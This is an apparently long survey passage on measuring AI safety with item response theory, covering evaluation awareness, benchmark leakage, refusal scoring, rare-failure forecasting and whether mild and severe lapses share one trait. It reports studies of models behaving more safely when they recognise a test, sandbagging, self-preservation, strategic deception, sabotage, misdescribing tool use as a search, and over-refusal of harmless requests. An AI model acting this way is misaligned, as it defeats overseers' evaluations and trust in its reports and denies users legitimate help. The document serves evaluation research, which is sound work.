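It is harder to show that recognizing a test makes models behave more safely. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire found that newer open models more often mention being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. Two versions of the OLMo model are a useful comparison because the only difference is that the later one had more reinforcement learning. Other evidence comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or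 weaken a pattern in a model's activations while it generates text. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the developers suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

Steering has a weakness as evidence, because the suppressed pattern may contribute directly to refusals. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the other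 sentences. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused less often.

The missing remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. The model also refused less often in responses that had never mentioned a test. When the researchers repeated the intervention but kept the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, they recovered about half of the lost refusals, while remarks about tests remained rare. If these shares can be added together, around 40% of the drop remains unexplained. Unspoken recognition of tests could account for it, but so could other effects of changing 5,000 neurons.

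Other studies of open models also found that models behave at most slightly differently when they mention being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they mention being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats detecting a test and changing behaviour in response as separate questions.

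Recognizing a test may even make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a prompt when they interpret it as a test of capability. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) raises the possibility that models may also take harmful actions in simulated environments because the actions have no real consequences. This matters for tests in which models use tools, since *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested considered in a majority of runs whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. δ can be negative for such tests.

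The most direct check is to place the same request in an obvious test and in a realistic conversation, then compare the refusal rates. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that replay the beginnings of real conversations and let the model under test continue them. With one method, models showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as they did in production traffic. Developers can also compare how often a model mentions tests during safety testing and in deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates for Beam, except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. This is evidence that the other tests are realistic, although the rates at which the model recognizes tests without saying so could still differ.

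Current evidence suggests that some models have high refusal rates partly because they recognize that they are being tested. It does not show that most safe responses depend on this recognition.

### What response patterns can reveal

Researchers can also look for extra caution in the responses themselves. A person-fit statistic measures how well a respondent's answers match the pattern the item response model predicts at the estimated trait level. Suppose a test has ten easy items (b = −2) and ten hard ones (b = 2), all with a = 1.5, and two models each pass ten items by responding safely. Both get a maximum-likelihood estimate of θ = 0. The first model passes every easy item and fails every hard one, which a model at θ = 0 would do 38% of the time. The second passes five of each. Its exact pattern is about ten trillion times less likely, so a single trait level explains its responses poorly.

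Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied such a statistic to the models they had instructed to behave with maximum caution on HarmBench. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged at least 90% of the runs when the caution applied to only some items, but 35% when it applied to every item. Yet uniform caution raised the estimate far more, by a median of 1.69 units compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution.

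Uniform caution is hard to detect because adding the same δ on every item gives the same response probabilities as an ordinary model with a trait level of θ + δ. For example, a model at θ = 1 has an 18% chance of a safe response to a hard item with a = 1.5 and b = 2. With 1.69 units of extra caution, the chance rises to 74%, the same as for an ordinary model at θ = 2.69. The two models also match on every other item, so no analysis of one set of responses can separate them. Selective caution raises the chance of a safe response on only some items, a pattern that no single value of θ fits well. The 35% detection rate for uniform caution is above the 10% false-alarm rate, presumably because the instruction did not affect all items equally.

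Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs by comparing each new estimate of a model's θ with an earlier one. This only works if the earlier responses were free of the extra caution, because the old and new estimates will match if a model has behaved more cautiously in every test since its release.

Person-fit checks are also useless for a perfect score, because it contains no unsafe response that could look out of place. The experiment tested caution produced by instructions, which may be easier to detect than caution learned in training.

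The same results limit how much test recognition can explain. If the models had already been as cautious as they could be on HarmBench, an instruction to be cautious would have changed little. The median rise of 1.69 shows that most had considerable room to be more cautious. They may still have been somewhat more cautious in the original runs because they recognized the test.

### Items leak into training or go out of date

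Developers and researchers publish many benchmarks openly, so test items can end up in training data. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the public files of JailbreakBench, a set of attacks on models' safeguards, contain 1,803 plain-text responses to jailbreak attempts, 940 of them marked as successful. Training on such files wouldn't necessarily make a model safer, because it could also teach the model the harmful responses. Safety scores are more likely to rise if a developer trains the model to refuse the leaked requests.

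*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides evidence of leakage in models that have had only their initial training. The researchers showed four such models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models wrote out further test questions that were not in the prompt, including the options and answers. The paper addresses inflated capability scores, but safety items could leak in the same way.

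Leakage can substantially raise a model's estimated θ. Suppose a model at θ = 1 takes 100 hard items like the one above, which it would normally pass 18% of the time. If 30 of the items were in its training data and it refuses all 30, it will average about 43 safe responses instead of 18, and its estimated θ will be about 1.8. Because all the items are equally hard, a person-fit statistic would show nothing unusual.

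*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong. For a safety test, this gives a lower bound rather than a correction, since the model might have refused the leaked requests anyway. Near the ceiling, this bound can be far below the score obtained by removing the leaked items. If a model scores 0.98 on 1,000 items and passes all 100 leaked ones, marking those wrong gives 0.88, while removing them gives 880 out of 900, or 0.978.

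It is also unclear what should count as a leak. *HARC* (2026), a study of a safety training method, reports that one of its training sets overlapped with the test attacks in topic but contained none of the exact prompts. Training on similar requests is a normal part of safety training, and what a model learns from them may carry over to real users. A search for exact matches can't show whether a model has learned to refuse a kind of harmful request or only requests worded like those in a benchmark.

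New items provide a better test. Researchers can first check that old and new items are equally difficult by giving both to models that finished training before either set was published. If newer models do better on the old items than on the new ones, leakage or training aimed at the benchmark is a likely cause. Researchers can repeat the comparison over time by generating fresh items, as a later section explains.

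An item can also become too easy without leaking. For example, developers have had years to train models against attacks like those in Anthropic Red Team. If newer models also resist comparable attacks they have never seen, θ has risen and the high scores are an ordinary ceiling effect.

### Any refusal counts as safe

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) defines refusal benchmarks as sets of harmful questions to which refusal is the only safe response. A system that refuses everything therefore gets a perfect score without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

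No developer would release such a system, but a milder form of the problem affects real models. Models that are stricter with harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so part of a high score can come from a general readiness to refuse. The section on whether one scale runs from mild to severe covers this trade-off.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark defines refusal, and the three benchmarks Feng and colleagues used define it differently. On SORRY-Bench, partial help with a harmful request counts as compliance, even if the response includes a disclaimer. On AgentHarm, which tests models on tasks with several steps, a whole run counts as a refusal if any of the model's messages is a refusal. A model could carry out the first steps of a harmful task, decline the last one and get the same score as a model that declined at once.

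Some tests leave refusals out instead. In the study by Popa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between 37.4% and 61.1% of the items under one of the explicit fake-bad instructions, and the researchers calculated its scores from the remaining answers. If 61.1% of answers were missing and 90% of the rest expressed a trait, the score would be 90%, but counting the missing answers as benign would lower it to 35%. The right choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the model responds when it does answer or how often it produces the undesirable response overall.

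Harmless requests that look harmful, such as those in OR-Bench-Hard, can expose blanket refusal. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may also answer these requests, so they can't identify extra caution during tests.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes predictions that researchers can test by changing one part of the evaluation.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would undercut it |
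|---|---|---|
| Training changed the disposition | The model also responds safely to new, harder items and in ordinary use | Unsafe responses return when the same requests appear in realistic conversations |
| The model gives desirable answers | Self-reports improve when several items together reveal the questionnaire, but behaviour doesn't change | Self-reports stay the same however the items appear, and they match behaviour |
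| The model recognises a test | The same requests get more refusals in an obvious test than in replayed conversations | Refusal rates are equal in both settings, although probes or the model's remarks show that it can tell them apart |
| Items leaked into training | Newer models do better on published items than on new ones that were equally hard for older models | Newer models do equally well on both sets |
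| Items went out of date | Newer models pass both old attacks and unseen attacks of the same kind, but still differ on harder items | Newer models still fail many of the old attacks |
| Scoring rewards any refusal | The model also refuses many harmless requests, or loses its high score under a stricter definition of refusal | The model refuses harmful requests, helps with similar harmless ones and scores about the same under different definitions |

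## Which extreme matters: dangerous models, differences among safe models, and rare inputs

Someone who wants a safety test to measure "in the tail" may be asking one of three questions. For each question, the table gives a decision that depends on the answer.

| Question | Decision | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model dangerous? | Whether to block a release | Items that only very unsafe models fail |
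| Which of these safe models is safer? | Which model to buy | Items that even safe models sometimes fail |
| How often will this model fail in use? | How many users to expose to it | A random sample of real use, or a forecast from one |

Screening out dangerous models and ranking safe ones both require estimating a model's position on the trait scale. A model's failure rate in use also depends on which inputs people send and how often, so a model near the top of the scale can still fail badly on an input that occurs once in a million conversations.

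### Screening and ranking need opposite items

Two items with a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of −3 and 2.5 are most informative at opposite ends of the scale, according to the information formula given earlier.

| Model's θ | Information from the item at b = −3 | Information from the item at b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.0 | 0.00007 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.79 |

Suppose a screening test has ten items like the easy one. A model at θ = −3 has a 50% chance of passing each item and passes all ten only 0.1% of the time. A model at θ = 0 passes all ten 98% of the time, and a model at θ = 2 almost always does. The test can't rank the last two models, but it separates both from the dangerous model at θ = −3. An item that every current model passes can therefore be well suited to screening even though it is useless for ranking those models.

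Ten items like the hard one would make a poor screening test, because blocking every model that failed all ten would block most average models. A model at θ = −3 would almost certainly fail them all, but an average model (θ = 0) would have a 94% chance of failing them all too.

A screening test can also tolerate some judge errors. If the judge wrongly marks 0.5% of safe responses as failures, about 5% of very safe models will have at least one recorded failure on the ten easy items. Flagging only models with at least two failures reduces false alarms to about 0.1% and still catches 99% of models at θ = −3.

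These figures assume that a dangerous model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. If it is three units more cautious whenever it recognises a test (δ = 3 in the previous section), it passes all ten items 98% of the time. The screening items also miss a model that behaves well except when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Calibrating the screening items requires models that fail them, which a later section discusses.

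### Scales that are precise only among the ill

Clinical researchers often use tests that measure reliably at only one end of a trait. Their symptom scales usually give higher scores to people who are more ill, the reverse of the direction of θ here. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of the Child Behaviour Checklist* reports that the subscales of this questionnaire on children's emotional and behavioural problems had reliabilities between 0.86 and 0.96 for children 1.5 to 3 standard deviations above the mean, but that reliability fell to 0.01 about one standard deviation below it. A benchmark of blunt harmful requests similarly measures differences among dangerous models much better than differences among safe ones.

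Reise, Du and colleagues (2021) examined an eight-item depression questionnaire that 3,000 adults had completed, in *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs*. Each item was a statement such as "I felt hopeless", with five answers from "never" to "always". About 18% of the adults answered "never" to every item. The lowest boundary between two answers, for the item about feeling sad, was at −0.65, so the questionnaire provided little information for distinguishing among people well below the mean.

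One response would be to write items for the lower range. Reise and Niels Waller questioned this advice as early as 1990, asking what it would mean to be low on alienation and how anyone could write an item for it. They later called such characteristics quasi-traits, which vary in degree at one end, while the other end means only that the problem is absent. For example, having less depression than most people is different from being elated. Reise and colleagues suggest that researchers push back when a reviewer asks for low-range items for such a trait, because those items may be impossible to write.

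### The same responses on a severity scale

If the healthy end of a trait means its absence, a scale that starts at zero may describe the trait better than one that runs from −∞ to +∞. Reise and colleagues compared the graded response model with a log-logistic model, which psychometricians have proposed for addiction. The log-logistic trait level is e raised to the power of the graded response trait level. Both models predict the same responses, but the questionnaire's precision is above the mean under the graded response model and mostly near zero under the log-logistic model. On the log-logistic scale, the questionnaire separates ill people from healthy ones well but can't reliably separate a severity of 6 from a severity of 8.

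The same change of scale applies to the 20-item safety test from earlier sections (a = 1.5, b = −1). Because a higher θ means a safer model, severity is e^(−θ).

| Model's θ | Standard error of θ | Severity | Standard error of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.70 | 20.1 | 14 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The test still can't separate the models at θ = 2 and θ = 3, but they differ by only 0.09 on the severity scale, compared with almost 13 for models at θ = −3 and θ = −2. If harm is proportional to severity, a developer should worry far more about letting a dangerous model through than about choosing the less safe of two safe models.

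Both scales predict the same responses, so researchers can't tell from test results whether harm is proportional to severity. Reise and colleagues argue that choosing a scale requires a theory of the disorder and evidence from outside the questionnaire. Addiction researchers have such a theory, in which the processes behind the disorder multiply one another's effects. AI researchers would need evidence about how failures in use and the damage they cause change with θ.

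Reise and colleagues also warn that adding more people without the disorder to the calibration sample raises the items' estimated discriminations. If the same happens in AI cohorts, adding many models that never fail could make a benchmark's items look more discriminating than they are. Some psychometricians avoid this inflation by treating people with no symptoms as a separate class, or by estimating susceptibility to a disorder separately from its severity.

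### Is "not deceptive" only an absence?

The answer determines whether harder deception items are worth looking for. A model that never tries to create a false belief can't do so less often, just as someone with no symptoms can't have fewer. Harder items might reward a model for volunteering awkward facts or admitting its own mistakes, which are good qualities that a model could lack without being deceptive. On this view, several models with perfect scores may be tied, and ranking them would reflect differences in candour or writing style rather than deception.

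Evidence from clinical questionnaires suggests that a scale may look one-sided because it asks only about problems. *Measuring strengths and weaknesses in dimensional psychiatry* reports that items on the E-SWAN questionnaires, which cover strengths as well as weaknesses, gave information from three standard deviations below the mean to three above. With a few exceptions, items on a traditional depression questionnaire gave information only at about one standard deviation above the mean, even when the researchers fitted both questionnaires on one scale. A single factor accounted for much of the variation, which is evidence that the strengths and symptoms belong at least partly to the same trait.

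A stronger objection is that a disposition covers situations that have not yet happened. Two models may show no "symptoms" of deception in ordinary conversations, yet one might lie when it would help finish a task, while the other might lie only when the incentive is much larger. Scenarios with increasing incentives could reveal this difference. If models that resist small incentives also resist larger ones more often than other models do, the scale continues beyond the point where deception disappears from ordinary conversations.

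Direct evidence from harmful requests shows that an apparent absence can hide differences. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a refusal benchmark. For each request, they took each model's single most predictable response, then sampled 10,000 varied ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
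|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe when they answer once, but repeated sampling shows larger differences. Judge errors could account for part of this, because one false alarm among 10,000 responses is enough to flag a request. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every response were safe. For Olmo, the judge flagged only 17.9%. If all of those were false alarms spread evenly over the requests, the rate would be about 1 in 50,000. Unless the judge raises false alarms much more often on the other models' responses, most of the difference between them and Olmo is real.

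Refusal therefore doesn't seem to end in a simple absence, at least for these models. It is still unclear whether deception does, since a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence about lying. In either case, a developer may have good reason to care about small differences between safe models. Over a billion conversations, a failure rate of one in a million produces a thousand failures, and a rate of two in a million produces two thousand.

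### What a run without failures can show

A test with no failures still limits how often the model can be failing. Suppose the chance of failure on a randomly chosen input is p. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

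The trials must be random draws from the population of inputs that the bound describes. A thousand refusals on a benchmark don't put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in real use, because the benchmark's requests aren't a random sample of what users send. The true rate could be much lower, since most users ask for nothing harmful, or higher, if users send kinds of input that the benchmark leaves out. Near-duplicates also weaken the bound because they reduce the effective number of trials. A judge that misses failures weakens it too. If the judge catches only half of them, 1,000 apparently clean trials leave an upper bound of about 0.6%.

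OpenAI has tried to base its tests on real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They counted failures in 20 categories and, after release, compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic. Across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

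The largest error for GPT-5.4 was far outside that range. The researchers predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 responses would show "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or 21 times as high. Most of the error appears to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, which can include unrealistic tools or a different procedure for generating responses. A confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error, so it doesn't reflect this kind of error.

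For GPT-5.4, the simulation also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If people who misuse the model are more common in the excluded traffic, the estimated rates are too low for the service as a whole. OpenAI also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

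### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same inputs by estimating each one's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An input that produced a refusal in the test may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a hundred. The highest values in the test indicate how high the elicitation probability of the worst input in a larger deployment is likely to be.

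The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of m test inputs.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie near a straight line.
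4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n inputs, and convert that score back to a probability.

A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 inputs, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These correspond to values of −log p of 13.8 and 9.2, a ratio of two thirds. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 inputs will have a probability of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. (The actual method fits the line to all ten points instead of just two.)

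Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model responds once to each input. That chance can be high even if no single input is especially dangerous. If each of a million inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with measured values for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

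| Average error, in powers of ten | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. About 72% of the forecasts for the worst input were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst input 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

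Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions or of a keyword in it. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses per request and searched them for a keyword. The average error for the worst input fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. But the failures in this test were much more common, because a few hundred samples can't measure probabilities far below 1%.

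The method also worked for inputs that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, such as a sales or medical adviser, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt made the unwanted answer more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option in an invented scenario may differ from taking the action.

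The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Extending the line to billions of inputs assumes that it stays straight over a range that nobody has checked. The line also rests on only ten points, so an unusual test sample can tilt it. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment inputs from the same source, but real attackers change their requests after seeing what fails, so the worst inputs in deployment may come from a different distribution than the test inputs.

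### More efficient estimates since 2025

Later studies have mainly reduced the computation needed to estimate rare probabilities. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on the whole response. To see enough harmful responses, they sampled from a copy of the model whose activations they had steered towards compliance. They weighted each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. A harmful response that the original would produce a thousand times less often than the steered copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights.

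The study also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss the inputs that contribute most of the risk.

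They then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were good. This was a much easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because the split was random, nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings, but the test didn't cover new kinds of request or much larger deployments.

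Researchers also study rare inputs for models that give the same response every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often random inputs make a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's most likely next output. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure whole responses without needing access to the model's weights. They start with random prompts, keep the share that produced the most extreme behaviour, generate variations of those and repeat. If they keep the top 10% three times and half of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or one in 2,000.

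Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for excessively long responses, and in the open models also for repetitive ones, so their results concern wasted computation rather than harmful content. A formula generates the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so models can be compared on exactly the same distribution. But the prompts need not resemble anything a user would type, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when the researchers used a different vocabulary. They therefore present the probabilities as controlled comparisons between models, not as failure rates in real use.

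## Whether one scale runs from mild to severe

Earlier examples placed very dangerous and very safe models on one trait scale, from θ = −3 to θ = 3. If such a scale is real, evaluators can estimate the risk of rare, serious lapses from common, minor ones. That estimate requires that mild and severe lapses reflect the same trait, that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model, and that a worse model does more of the same thing rather than something different.

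### An example from flattery to concealment

Suppose an AI assistant does a company's accounts. The table lists five ways it could mislead the user, with invented difficulties and a discrimination of 1.5. Avoiding the mildest lapse, flattery, has the highest difficulty because even fairly safe models flatter people, while only very unsafe ones hide serious errors.

| Lapse | Difficulty (b) | Chance of the lapse at θ = −3 | At θ = 0 | At θ = 3 |
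|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a mediocre report | 2 | 99.9% | 95% | 18% |
| Accepts a wrong figure because the user insists | 1 | 99.8% | 82% | 4.7% |
| Leaves an unwelcome finding out of a summary | 0 | 98.9% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Hides a small mistake of its own | −1.5 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Conceals a serious error of its own | −3 | 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

On this scale, a model that flatters in only 18% of cases would conceal a serious error about once in 8,000 opportunities. A few dozen flattery items would be enough for a rough estimate, whereas showing directly that the rate is so low would take about 24,000 trials without a failure. But the low rate is calculated entirely from the assumed curve, without any observed concealment, so its accuracy depends on the scale's assumptions.

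### Do mild and severe lapses reflect one trait?

If one trait underlies several kinds of lapse, models that tend to avoid one kind should also tend to avoid the others. Researchers can test this with factor analysis, which estimates how many unobserved variables it takes to reproduce the correlations between scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated θ for 134 models separately on each of their eight benchmarks, then looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor solution met the usual standard of 0.95 on a second measure, the comparative fit index, with a value of 0.97.

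| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation between the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark; OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench: 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

In this cohort, how strictly a model refuses harmful requests correlates 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with how truthfully it answers questions.

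The researchers are more confident about two dimensions than about three. The fit was never close by RMSEA, and only two factors passed one version of a test that compares them with random data. The researchers also fitted models with one to four traits directly to the item responses and checked the predictions on AI models left out of the fitting. A second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, was best with two traits.

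The third factor is also doubtful because the correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC may partly reflect how models word a refusal. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judge searches for set phrases. AdvBench also consists of plainly harmful requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd name for what it shares with Health-ORSC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated traits.

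These results count against a single trait of "safety". Spagliardi and colleagues make a similar point, giving the example of a model that resists direct harmful requests but follows instructions hidden in the material it reads. The results are only indirect evidence about the accounting assistant, because none of the eight benchmarks tests flattery or the concealment of errors.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested behaviours much closer to the example and found a single strong dimension. They ran 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, strategic deception and long-term sabotage. Many scenarios increased the pressure over several turns, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 60.2% of the variance. The second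 accounted for 7.8%, no more than random data would produce. Strategic deception had a correlation of 0.963 with the first component.

General capability explains part of this but is unlikely to explain all of it. The component correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had both scores. If two behaviours each correlated 0.8 with the component and had nothing else in common, they would correlate 0.64 with each other, and still 0.46 after adjusting for capability.

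Other explanations are harder to rule out. Claude Opus 4.5 judged every behaviour, so its general impression of a model's style could have raised or lowered all of that model's scores together. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. In that case, the correlations would last only as long as developers kept doing so. If a developer trained a model only to stop flattering people, the model's flattery score would no longer predict whether it concealed errors.

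The exceptions to the pattern are also uncertain because there were fewer models than behaviours. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) correlated only 0.232 with the component, but models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on it, so a ceiling effect could have weakened the correlation. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative correlation, −0.113. With 24 models, a correlation has to be about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this is little evidence that self-preservation tends to fall as the other behaviours rise.

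### A top refusal score can mean over-refusal

The two studies may disagree partly because they treat refusal differently. Petrova and Burden reserve the top score for responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so refusing everything shouldn't earn it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use data from several benchmarks that reward refusal and one, OR-Bench-Hard, that rewards answering.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with scores on OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. If the relation is linear, a model two standard deviations above average on HarmBench will typically be about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations below average on OR-Bench-Hard. Its high HarmBench score may mean that it refuses too much. The correlations leave roughly 40% to 55% of the variance unexplained, so a model can still do well on both, but we need both scores to tell.

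An average of the scores hides this trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three benchmarks as scored and found that 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is more consistent because it measures one thing, the readiness to refuse, but the model at the top of that ranking isn't necessarily the safest. The researchers recommend reporting separate scores where benchmarks measure different traits, and justifying the weights of any combined score.

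### Is the order of difficulty the same for every model?

Severity is the harm a lapse would do, while difficulty is the trait level at which a model avoids the lapse half the time. A severe lapse can be common if the pressure is strong enough. In Petrova and Burden's scenarios, models averaged 2.96 out of 5 on strategic deception and 3.12 on long-term sabotage, but 4.65 on harmful content. These averages depend on how much pressure the scenarios applied. To compare flattery with concealment, evaluators would have to vary the seriousness of the act independently of the pressure to commit it.

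The order of difficulty can also change along the scale when items differ in discrimination. Suppose a flattery item has b = 2 and a = 0.5, and a concealment item has b = −1 and a = 3. A model at θ = 0 responds safely to the flattery item 27% of the time and to the concealment item 95% of the time. At θ = −3, the chances are 8% and 0.2%, so the flattery item is easier. The order stays the same for every model only if all items discriminate equally, which they don't on any of the eight benchmarks above.

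A more serious problem is that an item's curve can differ between groups of models. Measurement invariance means that models with the same θ have the same chance of a safe response, whichever group they belong to. An item that violates this has differential item functioning (DIF). A difference in average scores isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may really be safer.

Suppose a developer trains its models specifically not to flatter. For these models, the difficulty of the flattery items falls from 2 to −4, while the concealment item stays at −3. One of these models, with θ = −3, takes ten flattery items and passes eight, about as many as expected. An evaluator who uses the old difficulty will estimate its θ at 2.9 and predict that it conceals a serious error once in about 7,000 opportunities, when it actually does so half the time.

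To detect DIF, researchers need anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult for both groups. They use the anchors to put the groups on a common scale and then check whether any other item differs in difficulty between them. Without anchors, they can't tell whether the flattery items became easier or the models became safer while all the other items became harder.

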